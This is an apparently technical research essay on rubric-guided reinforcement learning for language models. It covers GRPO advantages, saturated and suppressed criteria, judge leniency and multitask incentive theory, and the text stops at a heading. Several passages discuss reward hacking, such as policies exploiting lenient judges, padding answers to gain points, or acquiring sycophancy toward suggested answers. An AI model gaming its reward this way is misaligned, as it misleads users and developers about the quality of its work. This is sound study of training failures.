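# Which Rubric Criteria Reinforcement Learning Improves and Which It Neglects

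## How a rubric becomes a reward and how one criterion is followed through training

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Such a program can't score a reply to a question about a patient's symptoms, because a good reply has to be accurate, reasonably complete, readable and safe. For these questions, developers now often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt. A second language model, the training judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts. The reward can rise while some criteria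 improve quickly and others stay flat or get worse.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applies one fixed set of written principles to every prompt, and Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that turns short written rules directly into reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each prompt its own checklist and trained on the checklist score. The researchers, working at the data company Scale AI, had language models write the rubrics from reference answers, with about 7.5 criteria per question for some 20,000 medical questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents,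 and 4 for explaining why doctors correct the acidosis only partly at first.

### From verdicts to one number

As a smaller example of the arithmetic, suppose a user writes that she is 28 weeks pregnant and that a blood test shows mild anaemia, and asks why this happens and what she should do. The prompt, weights and verdicts below are hypothetical. The criteria resemble examples that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives of the kinds of item found in medical rubrics.

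| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses treatment options for anaemia in pregnancy | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| States that plasma grows faster than red cell mass and so dilutes the blood | 5 | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| Advises seeing a clinician before taking anything | 3 | yes | no | yes | no | 50% |
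| Uses plain language | 3 | no | yes | no | no | 25% |
| Contains no false medical statement | 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | 75% |
| **Reward** | **20** | **0.35** | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0.45** | |

The judge fills in the yes and no cells. Mahmoud and colleagues give it the prompt, one response and the whole rubric in a single call, and it returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for every criterion. Their instructions require all parts of a compound criterion to be present, but one example is enough for lists that follow "such as" or "including". Other work, such as *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), queries the judge once per criterion. The choice seems to matter little, since agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points when Mahmoud and colleagues regraded medical responses one criterion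 at a time.

The reward is then the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With v = 1 for a yes and v = 0 for a no,

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Response 1 earns 4 points for the treatment options and 3 for the advice, so its reward is 7/20, or 0.35. This is a static weighted sum, meaning that the weights are set before training and do not change with the policy's performance. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. That version did best overall in their tests, but it produces no verdicts on individual criteria, so the reward doesn't show which criteria improved or declined.

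When a rubric lists faults, some scoring rules subtract points for each fault that appears, while others, including the one Mahmoud and colleagues use, add points for each fault that doesn't. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the same responses from their untrained policy score 0.212 under the first rule and 0.474 under the second. This difference is large enough to make comparisons between papers misleading.

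### What the policy learns from the number

The usual training rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, computes their average reward, and makes the responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The four responses in the example above have an average reward of 0.50, so training reinforces responses 2 and 3 and discourages 1 and 4. Real groups are larger. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, as did Mahmoud and colleagues.

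By this point the verdicts are no longer separate. *CoCA* (2026) describes the standard procedure as giving every token in a response the same advantage, regardless of which criteria the response met. Response 1 contains both sensible advice to see a clinician and a false statement, and the update makes the words of both less likely.

Only differences in reward within the group affect the update. If every response scores 0.9, none is above average and the group contributes nothing. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) makes this point about rubrics that the policy has outgrown. The same reasoning applies to each criterion in the table. A criterion's pass rate is the share of responses that meet it. A criterion is saturated if every response in the group meets it (the one on treatment options), never-met if none does (the plasma claim), and mixed if some do and some do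 not (the remaining three). Saturated and never-met criteria add the same amount to every response's score, so only mixed criteria can affect the ranking.

These states describe only a small sample of responses. A policy that meets a criterion 5% of the time will show no success in about two thirds of groups of eight, and in 44% of groups of sixteen. *RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, tested this by sampling more responses for criteria that none of eight responses had met. With 32 further attempts, 17% of the criteria had at least one success, and with 64 attempts, 21% did. So "never-met" sometimes means rarely met, though most of these criteria remained unmet even after 64 attempts. States also change as the policy changes. *RARE* (2026) counts each original criterion the first time all eight responses earn full credit on it, and this count grows throughout training, faster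 towards the end.

### Presence and absence

A presence criterion requires a response to include something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format feature, while an absence criterion requires it to avoid something, such as a false claim or a forbidden item. In the anaemia rubric, only the ban on false statements is an absence criterion. Some criteria could be classed as either. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues count style requirements as presence criteria, but "jargon-free" could also be read as a ban on jargon.

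The sign of a criterion's weight doesn't reliably show whether the criterion rewards adding content or avoiding bad content. A criterion that forbids errors can have a positive weight, which a response earns by being accurate. In the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, 13.1% of all items are "pitfalls" with negative weights, but their instructions to the rubric-writing model allow a pitfall to begin with "Does not mention". Such an item penalises an omission, and a response avoids the penalty by adding the missing remark, so the item is effectively a presence criterion. Counting negative items therefore overstates how much of a rubric discourages bad content.

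Sorting the criteria by what the judge has to check avoids the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts this way. Presence criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria for 8.6%, with the rest uncategorised. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

### Three things "cheap" can mean

The imbalance may arise because training improves the easy criteria and neglects the hard ones. But "easy" has at least three meanings here, and a criterion can be easy in one sense but not in another.

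A criterion may be easy for training to improve because the policy already meets it some of the time, and GRPO can only reinforce successes that appear in the sampled group. But a policy that often meets a criterion cannot necessarily meet it at will. The untrained policy of Mahmoud and colleagues satisfied 59.4% of the criteria that forbid something, measured by weight, against 25.6% of those that ask for a safety disclaimer. Yet adding a stock sentence can supply a disclaimer, whereas adding text cannot satisfy a ban, and each new claim is another chance to break it.

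A criterion may also be easy to meet because the policy could satisfy it with an added sentence. The plasma claim takes only one line, yet none of the four responses contains it. *RuACT* measured how far a model's ability can differ from its habits, using 100 pairs of a prompt and a never-met criterion. Fresh responses from Qwen3-4B, a small open model left untrained for this test, met the criterion 1.13% of the time. When the prompt stated the criterion, the figure rose to 91.25%. A generic instruction raised it only to 3.38%, although that instruction was not matched for length. The test measures what the model can do on request, and some of those criteria may need more than a sentence. Still, it shows that a policy won't necessarily learn a criterion quickly just because it could meet it at once, since GRPO can't reinforce a success that appears only when the prompt asks for it.

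The third meaning concerns a judge that credits the criterion too readily. Suppose a response to the anaemia question says only that blood changes in pregnancy. A lax judge might accept this as the plasma claim, and the policy would receive 5 points for a fact it never stated. Mahmoud and colleagues found this sort of error repeatedly: judges accepted one half of a two-part requirement, inferred an unstated claim from the context, or gave credit for merely addressing the right general topic. In 10.3% of its medical verdicts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model often used as a judge, gave credit that a majority of stronger judges refused, compared with 4.8% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for this error more directly, by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still awards the point.

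### Following a criterion from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers measure how training affects performance on a criterion by saving copies of the policy at intervals (checkpoints), having each copy answer the same prompts, and grading all the answers against the same rubrics. They keep the prompts fixed because the reward logged during training comes from changing prompts, so an easy batch can look like progress.

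Because rubrics differ from prompt to prompt, the plasma claim may occur only once in the whole dataset. Researchers can track that one criterion on its one prompt, which gives a noisy curve, or average over all criteria of one kind, such as disclaimers. Most published curves show averages, and their quality depends on how the criteria are sorted into kinds and on the sample. *Autorubric* (2026) derives its categories from keywords, plots the pass rate for each category using four response groups per checkpoint, and labels the result exploratory.

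The identity of the grader matters more, because a curve drawn from the training judge's verdicts cannot distinguish a policy that has learned to meet a criterion from one that has learned what this judge will accept. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore graded a fixed set of 300 test prompts per domain every 25 training iterations, using both the training judge and a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that never gave reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar design, with one stronger judge from another model family and a check every 20 steps. The important measure is the change in the gap between the two curves. The gap stays constant if a judge is equally generous throughout training, but widens if the policy changes in ways only one judge rewards.

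The panel is also made up of language models, and it makes mistakes. Measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts, its members score 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. These scores are within the range of agreement between human graders, so the panel is more reliable than a weak training judge, but its verdicts are still far from certain.

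A gain in percentage points has to be judged against the starting pass rate, because a criterion that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points. The share of headroom closed accounts for this by dividing the gain by the distance from the starting pass rate to 100%. A rise from 40% to 60% closes a third of the headroom, while a rise from 85% to 95% closes two thirds with half as many points. In the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, specific factual claims gained 12.5 points and style requirements gained 5.7, a ratio of more than two to one. But style started much higher, so the shares of headroom closed were closer, at 16% for factual claims and 12% for style.

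The measure is unstable near 100%, where a few changed verdicts shift it a lot. It also relies on full marks being attainable, which may be false if two criteria conflict or the judge is wrong about one of them. It means little for a criterion that gets worse, where the drop in points is more useful.

### Four possible causes

There are four possible explanations for why some criteria contribute to a rise in the rubric total while others do not, and each could apply to the anaemia example.

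The way the scores are combined could be responsible. The policy learns from their sum, so training can discourage a response even when it meets one of the criteria. For example, training discourages both response 1, which advises seeing a clinician, and response 4, which does not.

The rubric's content could also be responsible. Only 5 of the 20 points depend on leaving something out, and no criterion requires brevity, so a policy loses no points for padding its answers with correct but irrelevant material.

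Judge error can change how the responses in a group rank. If the judge mistakenly credits response 1 with the plasma claim, its reward rises from 0.35 to 0.60. That is above the new group average of 0.56, so training now reinforces the only response with a false medical statement.

Finally, the policy may never produce the behaviour a criterion rewards. None of the four responses states the plasma claim, so all four miss the same points, and multiplying the claim's weight by ten would not change their ranking.

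These causes can look alike on a chart of pass rates. A flat line for the plasma claim might mean that no response ever made the claim, or that the responses that made it scored badly on everything else. A rising line might mean that the policy improved or that the judge is easy to satisfy. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They can use a different judge on the same responses, apply a different formula to the same verdicts, use different criteria for the same prompts, or help the policy produce a first success.

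## What the training rule predicts about which criteria move

The verdicts in a response group are enough to calculate how strongly GRPO favours each criterion under a static weighted sum. This strength is the sum of the advantages of the responses that meet the criterion. On balance, the update makes those responses more likely if the sum is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### The signal for one criterion

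Let vⱼ be 1 if a response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Let pⱼ be the criterion's pass rate in the group, G the number of responses, R̄ their average reward and σ the standard deviation of their rewards. The summed advantage is then

Sⱼ = Σ vⱼ(R − R̄) / σ = G · Cov(vⱼ, R) / σ,

where the sum runs over the responses in the group. The deviations R − R̄ add up to zero, so subtracting pⱼ from every verdict leaves the sum unchanged, which is why it equals a covariance. It is positive when the responses that meet the criterion score above the group's average.

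Because R is a weighted sum of verdicts, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(vⱼ, R) = wⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + Σ wₖCov(vⱼ, vₖ),

where this sum runs over all the other criteria k. Dividing the reward by the total weight, as in the anaemia example, shrinks the covariance and σ by the same factor, so Sⱼ stays the same.

The first part, the criterion's own term, is largest when half the responses meet the criterion. Both parts are zero for saturated and never-met criteria, whatever the weight. This is why Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, criticise static weights, which use a single number for both how much a criterion matters in the final answer and how useful it is for training the current policy.

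The second part comes from the rest of the rubric. If responses that meet criterion j also tend to meet criterion k, each criterion raises the other's signal. Longer answers can have this effect because they cover more of the rubric's items. If mostly weak answers meet criterion j, its covariances with the other criteria are negative and can outweigh criterion j's own term. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation*, call such a criterion suppressed. Their definition requires that at least one response meets the criterion and that the advantages of the responses that meet it sum to a negative number, or to exactly zero if fewer than half the responses meet it. In one medical run, they found at least one suppressed criterion in more than half of the samples.

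### An example with four responses

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric gives 2 points for mentioning fluids (M1), 2 for mentioning rest (M2) and 3 for working out the correct dose of medicine from the child's weight (H). The policy samples four responses.

| Response | M1, weight 2 | M2, weight 2 | H, weight 3 | Reward in points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
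| A | yes | yes | no | 4 | +0.90 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 4 | +0.90 |
| C | no | no | yes | 3 | −0.30 |
| D | yes | no | no | 2 | −1.51 |

The average reward is 3.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Only response C has the correct dose, the criterion with the most weight, yet its advantage is negative, so the update makes it less likely. Splitting the covariances shows why this happens.

| Criterion | Own term | From M1 | From M2 | From H | Covariance with reward | Summed advantage |
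|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.375 | | 0.250 | −0.563 | 0.063 | +0.30 |
| M2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | | −0.375 | 0.375 | +1.81 |
| H | 0.563 | −0.375 | −0.250 | | −0.063 | −0.30 |

Although H has the largest own term of the three, it loses because the response that meets it mentions neither fluids nor rest. M1 and M2 have the same weight, but M2's signal is six times as large as M1's because the worst response in the group also mentions fluids.

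H would receive a positive signal in this group if its weight were slightly larger. If the weight is w, response C scores w and the group average is (10 + w)/4, so C is above average only if w exceeds 10/3. The example uses 3. H would also receive a positive signal at its present weight if response C mentioned fluids, because C would then score 5, the best in the group, and its advantage would be +1.15. So the same criterion with the same weight can receive a positive or a negative signal, depending on what else is in the response that meets it.

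The total reward should still rise. Multiplying each criterion's summed advantage by its weight and adding the results always gives Gσ, which is never negative. Here, 2(0.30) + 2(1.81) + 3(−0.30) is about 3.32, which matches 4 × 0.83. GRPO therefore favours a higher total while discouraging the only response with the correct dose, even though the judge made no mistake.

The standard deviation σ also depends on how the criteria covary. The variance of the total reward is the sum of its components' variances and all the covariances between them (*CorrGRPO*, 2026). In the example, the variances of the three weighted criteria add up to 3.44, and the negative covariances reduce this to 0.69. Every criterion in a group shares the same σ, so dividing by it doesn't change their order.

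However, dividing by σ can cancel a weight completely. If only one criterion is mixed, σ equals that criterion's weight times √(p(1 − p)), and the criterion's summed advantage becomes G√(p(1 − p)). A criterion that calls for an overdose warning then gets the same training signal whether its weight is 1 or 10. A weight matters only relative to the weights of the other mixed criteria for the same prompt.

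### Criteria and habits that occur together

How much the second part of the covariance matters depends on how strongly criteria correlate in practice. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations between five rubric criteria over 210 attempts. They range from 0.45 to 0.74 and average about 0.60, which suggests the five criteria measure only two or three underlying qualities.

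If correlations of 0.60 held within a response group, and the five criteria had equal weights and variances, each criterion's own term would supply 29% of its signal and the other four criteria would supply the rest. A correlation of 0.60 is probably too high for GRPO, where a response group contains answers by one policy to one prompt. The 210 attempts come from several different agents, so part of their correlation reflects some agents being better than others.

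The same formula applies to qualities that the rubric doesn't mention. Such a quality has a weight of zero, so it has no term of its own, but its covariances with the rewarded criteria can still raise or lower it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that this follows from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. In training, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability.

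The first test of this rule used an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality score, not on the trait. The trait increased when it correlated positively with quality and decreased when it correlated negatively, but it could not change if no response had it. The second test trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

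The Price equation closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured. But they calculated each change from the response probabilities before and after the update, so the match confirms the accounting but doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the change from the rewards alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, made forecasts in advance. They worked with reward models, which give a response one learned score instead of a verdict per criterion. They retrained copies of one such model to score responses higher or lower for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, or lists of resources. Then they sampled responses from six partly trained policies and calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. They fixed the forecasts before starting their 54 training runs.

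The forecasts predicted the right direction of change in all 20 cases where they agreed across the six policies. They also explained 82% of the change in formatting and length after 200 steps. Another forecast, based on how much the reward model rewarded each listed feature, explained only 50%. The difference came from length, which wasn't on the list but changed along with the listed features. These figures leave out two of the eight altered reward models, because many responses in those runs grew until they hit the length limit.

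The covariances also go out of date. Wang and colleagues used them to rank their edits by how far each would widen the gap between the reward and the scores of stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed one. By step 200 the observed order had reversed, although the predictions held for a separate set of ordinary reward-model upgrades. Recalculating the covariances at a later checkpoint showed that some incentives had grown or changed sign. For a rubric, the initial pass rates and covariances should therefore predict the early part of a run much better than the end.

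### Why rare successes grow slowly

Even when a criterion has no harmful covariances, GRPO can reinforce it only if at least one response in the sampled group satisfies it. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 8 responses contains at least one success about 15% of the time, and a group of 16 about 28% of the time. At a pass rate of 30%, a group of 8 contains one about 94% of the time. If a prompt appears five times in a run, with 8 responses each time, and the pass rate stays at 2%, the policy has a 45% chance of never producing a success on that prompt.

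A simple model shows how this disadvantage builds up. Suppose each criterion has its own adjustable parameter θ, that its pass rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that the criteria are independent of each other. The expected reward is the sum of the weights times the pass rates. Its slope with respect to one criterion's parameter is wp(1 − p), so gradient ascent changes the parameter at that rate. A change in the parameter, in turn, changes the pass rate by a factor of p(1 − p). The pass rate therefore grows in proportion to

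w[p(1 − p)]².

The squared factor is 0.00038 for a criterion at 2% and 0.0441 for one at 30%, so with equal weights the second improves about 115 times as fast. Rubric weights often run from 1 to 5, which is too narrow a range to offset this difference. The rare criterion speeds up as it becomes more common, but it still takes about 16 times as long as the other to reach 50%, and it spends 94% of that time below 30%. On a chart, it would look flat for most of the run and then rise steeply.

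*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) provides the nearest published basis for this model. It shows that, for a simple policy that scores each response from a list of features, the gradient equals the covariance between the features and the advantage. If the features are the rubric verdicts and the criteria are independent, the growth rate above follows.

The factor of 115 depends on the form of the update. Wang and colleagues analyse a basic update that multiplies the probabilities of whole responses directly. Under that rule, the pass rate grows in proportion to wp(1 − p), and the factor is about 11. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation and no other criterion is mixed in, the factor is about 35 for large groups. All three versions favour the criterion at 30%, but none of these factors is an estimate for a real run.

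*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) supports the general point by proving an upper limit on the expected gradient for a prompt. The limit shrinks with the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3, whatever the average reward. A policy whose answers are all equally poor therefore learns almost nothing from that prompt. In experiments with GPT-2 and T5, two small models from 2019, three of seven datasets contained many such prompts. The Adam optimizer didn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and those prompts still contributed almost nothing compared with the others.

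Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this to training time in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They proved that a given improvement takes longer when the reward varies less across the responses a policy is likely to write. A reward that ranks every pair of responses correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate reward. The best reward also depends on the policy. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy, and all assume exact gradients, but experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

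By the same reasoning, an expert rubric can be accurate and still train a given policy slowly, if that policy already meets half the criteria and never meets the rest. However, these theorems concern the total reward for a prompt. Easy criteria can give the total plenty of variance while a hard one contributes none, so high variance in the total doesn't mean that every criterion is improving. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when the rewards in a group differ only slightly, but not when they are all equal.

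The simple model leaves out much of what happens in a real run, including the effects of sharing parameters across criteria. A language model that learns to give exact doses in response to one question may start giving them elsewhere, so it can improve on a criterion that none of its earlier responses to that prompt had met. Shared parameters can also do harm, as when a habit of adding disclaimers spreads to questions that don't need them.

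The model also assumes a perfect judge, but p in the formulas is the pass rate that the training judge reports, including its mistakes. Suppose the policy gives the correct dose in 2% of responses, and the judge also accepts "use the recommended dose", which appears in another 28%. The reported pass rate then grows quickly, as it would for any criterion at 30%, and most of the growth can come from responses with the vague sentence.

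### Criteria that compete

In the simple model, every criterion eventually reaches 100%, so the neglected ones improve later. Neglect lasts only if meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) bases its argument on how difficult each criterion is to meet. Under a weighted sum, a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can earn the same reward as a reminder to drink water. The decision requires clinical reasoning that the policy may not be capable of, while the reminder takes one sentence. Maximising expected reward therefore doesn't favour the decision over the reminder. The paper presents this as a claim about what the reward favours and doesn't claim to prove that training produces this result.

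It also tests the claim before training, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changes. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas naming only the general topic changed it by −0.4. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by +0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. These last three changes are too small to tell apart from no change, because paraphrasing an answer also moved the reward by about one point.

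These results show what the reward would favour if the policy produced such edits. GRPO has no term for a criterion's difficulty, which affects training through the pass rate because a policy rarely meets hard criteria. The arguments from difficulty and covariance therefore give the same prediction for the start of a run, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why a policy capable of both behaviours would continue to produce only one.

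Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) addresses this directly. In the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, and an employer can measure only one of them. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

Let t₁ be the effort on the measured task, t₂ the effort on the unmeasured one, and C(t₁, t₂) the agent's cost. The agent increases each effort until one more unit costs as much as it pays. The unmeasured task pays nothing, so the agent stops where its marginal cost is zero. t₂ can still be positive at that point, because the agent in this model may enjoy some work for its own sake. Paying more for the measured task raises t₁, and each extra unit of t₁ changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. C₁₂ measures how much an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal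 cost of the other, and C₂₂ is always positive.

If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and effort shifts away from the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is negative when work on one task makes the other easier, and the unmeasured task then benefits. For example, a teacher who covers basic skills more thoroughly might find it easier to teach advanced thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a building contractor who can put all his effort into either finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, or getting the details right, which she can't. If the house is worthless unless the details are right, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time.

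*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this reasoning to AI rewards. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and safely, but not for making room for other drivers. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) proved a formal version of this argument. They assume that an AI system has a fixed amount of effort, that more effort on a quality brings diminishing returns, and that the system behaves as if it partly maximised the evaluation score. Under those assumptions, a quality the evaluation leaves out never gets more effort than it should, and usually gets less.

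This proof depends mainly on the fixed budget, which makes all qualities compete for effort, including those that earn reward. Wang and Huang state that a quality gets too much effort whenever its reward exceeds its true value, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. If the reward for a second quality exceeds its value by far more, effort can shift to the second and leave the first with too little. In a rubric, a criterion with a generous weight could likewise get too little effort if an easier one has an even more generous weight.

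A language model doesn't get tired, so this argument applies only if some other resource is limited. Response length is one such resource, either because the developer sets a maximum or because readers benefit from short answers. Accuracy can be another. Each added claim may be false, so a criterion that rewards completeness competes with one that forbids errors.

A negative covariance between two criteria doesn't always mean that they compete in this way. Covariance measures whether the policy's current responses tend to meet both criteria together, while the economic model concerns whether the agent is able to meet both. In the fever example, the covariance was negative because no response both gave the correct dose and mentioned fluids. But a response could easily do both, and once the policy wrote one, it would score above the others and the conflict would disappear. Completeness and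 brevity would still conflict after any amount of training.

### Predictions that training runs can test

A criterion's starting pass rate should predict its early progress better than its weight does. Criteria that the policy meets 20% to 80% of the time should improve first. Those with pass rates near zero should stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly, if they rise at all. If criteria the policy never met at the start improved as fast as those it sometimes met, that would be evidence against the simple model and would suggest that skills learned on one prompt transfer to others.

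Raising the weight of a never-met criterion should have little or no effect. For a suppressed criterion, the signal should change from negative to positive once the weight exceeds a threshold, like the 10/3 in the fever example. If a criterion is the only mixed one for its prompt, changing its weight should not affect the update on that prompt.

Criteria with similar pass rates should still improve at different speeds if their covariances with the reward differ. Researchers can test this by calculating each criterion's covariance at one checkpoint and comparing it with how much its pass rate changes over the next few dozen steps. The predictions should become less accurate as the policy changes, and recalculating the covariances should restore some accuracy. If the covariances predicted no better than the pass rates alone, most of the imbalance would have to come from something other than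 the weighted sum.

Presence and absence criteria should also differ, although the formula doesn't distinguish them directly. Longer answers tend to meet more presence criteria, so these criteria should strengthen each other's training signals. Longer answers also tend to contain more errors, so a criterion that forbids errors should improve less than its pass rate and weight suggest, and may get worse. The effect should be smaller under a strict length limit, because the policy can gain fewer points by adding text.

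Qualities outside the rubric should decline only where they compete with rewarded ones. If no criterion rewards brevity, answers should get longer while extra text earns points. Clear organisation, by contrast, might improve without being rewarded if it helps a response meet other criteria. A longer training run can help distinguish delay from competition, because a delayed criterion should eventually catch up, while two competing criteria should level off with at least one below 100%.

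## How many criteria give the policy anything to learn from

Saturated and never-met criteria cancel out of the advantage, so at any given moment the policy can learn only from mixed criteria, which some responses in a group meet and others don't. Tyagi and colleagues measured what share of criteria were mixed before training. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B, wrote groups of responses to 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from a new dataset that pairs each question with an image, such as a chart or a receipt. GPT-5.4-mini judged every response on every criterion.

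Depending on the model and dataset, 17–26% of the criteria were saturated and 20–33% were never met, which leaves roughly half mixed. Tyagi and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a criterion's weight and the variance of its verdicts, p(1 − p). Across low, medium and high weights, the share of mixed criteria was 50–52% in the image dataset and 55–59% in HealthBench.

They also found that 45–51% of the reward weight within categories such as completeness or truthfulness lay on criteria that couldn't affect the update. Under a plain weighted sum, GRPO would compute the same advantages without those criteria, so this doesn't mean that half of the update is wasted. The figure measures how much of what the rubric's writers asked for is absent from training at that moment. But if the reward gives every category an equal share, as one of the rewards in the same paper does, a mixed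 criterion counts for less when the rest of its category is saturated or never-met.

A snapshot shows only where training starts. As the policy learns from other prompts, it may start to meet criteria it never met before, and it may come to meet some mixed criteria every time. The snapshot also sorts criteria by pass rate alone, so its mixed half includes any suppressed criteria, and the share that would receive a positive signal is probably smaller than half.

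### Counts during training

Xia and colleagues counted during training instead. They trained Qwen3-4B on the medical questions and rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published, with Qwen3-32B as the training judge. In the first version of their paper, over 83% of samples (each a prompt with its response group) had at least one never-met criterion throughout training, with an average of 2.5 per sample.

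The 83% is a share of rubrics, so it can't be compared directly with the 20–33% of criteria found by Tyagi and colleagues. If 30% of criteria were never met and these were spread randomly across rubrics of seven criteria, 92% of the rubrics would contain at least one. The medical rubrics average about 7.5 criteria, so 2.5 never-met criteria is about a third of a rubric, close to the top of the range for untrained models. Xia and colleagues had also made the set harder by removing every prompt on which Qwen3-4B scored above 0.9.

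Their definition of a suppressed criterion includes some criteria whose summed advantage is exactly zero, to cover ties. Suppose each of four responses meets a different criterion and all four criteria have the same weight. The rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the update reinforces none of the four behaviours, although each appeared. The definition counts a criterion with a sum of zero as suppressed only if fewer than half the responses in the group meet it, because a saturated criterion also has a sum of zero but needs no further improvement.

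By this definition, the first version of the paper found suppressed criteria in over 57% of samples, with an average of 1.8 per sample. In the revised version, *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports them in over 25% of samples, again for Qwen3-4B on the medical set, with an average of more than 1.2 among the samples that have any. The wording of the definition can't explain the drop, because the revision also counts zero-sum criteria that exactly half of the group meets, which could only raise the total. The lower figures replace the earlier ones, but they deserve some caution because the share of samples with suppressed criteria fell by more than half between versions.

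Small groups can also produce suppressed criteria by chance, even when no two criteria conflict. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and each response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. Over many groups, all four criteria receive a positive signal on average. But in a single group of eight, the responses that meet one criterion will sometimes miss the others. Each criterion therefore has about a 7% chance of being suppressed under the revised definition, which gives an average of 0.29 suppressed criteria per group. The revised counts imply at least 0.30 per sample (25% times 1.2).

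The two numbers are close partly by coincidence, since real criteria are correlated and have unequal weights and pass rates. But because they are close, the count can't distinguish bad luck in one group from a lasting conflict. Bad luck evens out as the policy returns to the same prompt or answers similar ones, whereas a lasting negative covariance keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. Sampling a second group from the same checkpoint would help tell them apart, because a criterion that loses out through conflict should usually lose out again.

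In the first version of the paper, Xia and colleagues found more suppressed criteria on test prompts, on average, after ordinary GRPO training than before it. They suggest that when a policy meets more criteria, there are more for the rest of the rubric to outweigh. Chance would also increase the number, since each criterion that becomes mixed can then end up with a negative sum. The paper is mainly about a training method that reduces both kinds of failure.

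### How criteria saturate

*RARE* tracks how criteria lose their signal when every response meets them. Its policy, also a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes video scripts in groups of eight. Each criterion has several score levels and saturates only when all eight scripts receive full marks. The cumulative share of original criteria that have saturated at least once rises faster later in training.

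The steepening means that saturation is becoming more frequent as the policy changes. The policy sees each request only twice in a run, and each criterion can be counted only once. If the chance of saturation were the same at every visit, the curve would flatten during the second pass, because some criteria would already have been counted.

A criterion stays in the curve's count even if later scripts fail it, so the curve does not show how many criteria are saturated at one time. *RARE* replaces saturated criteria with new ones during training, and it retested the old criteria from 940 of these replacements on new scripts. All eight new scripts earned full marks on the old criteria in 56.0% of cases at the end of the first pass through the data, and in 66.3% by the end of training. In the other cases at least one script fell short, but most of these lapses were limited, since 90.4% of individual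 scripts earned full marks at the end of training. The training reward no longer included the old criteria by then, so the figures might be higher under a fixed rubric.

### Why the shares differ

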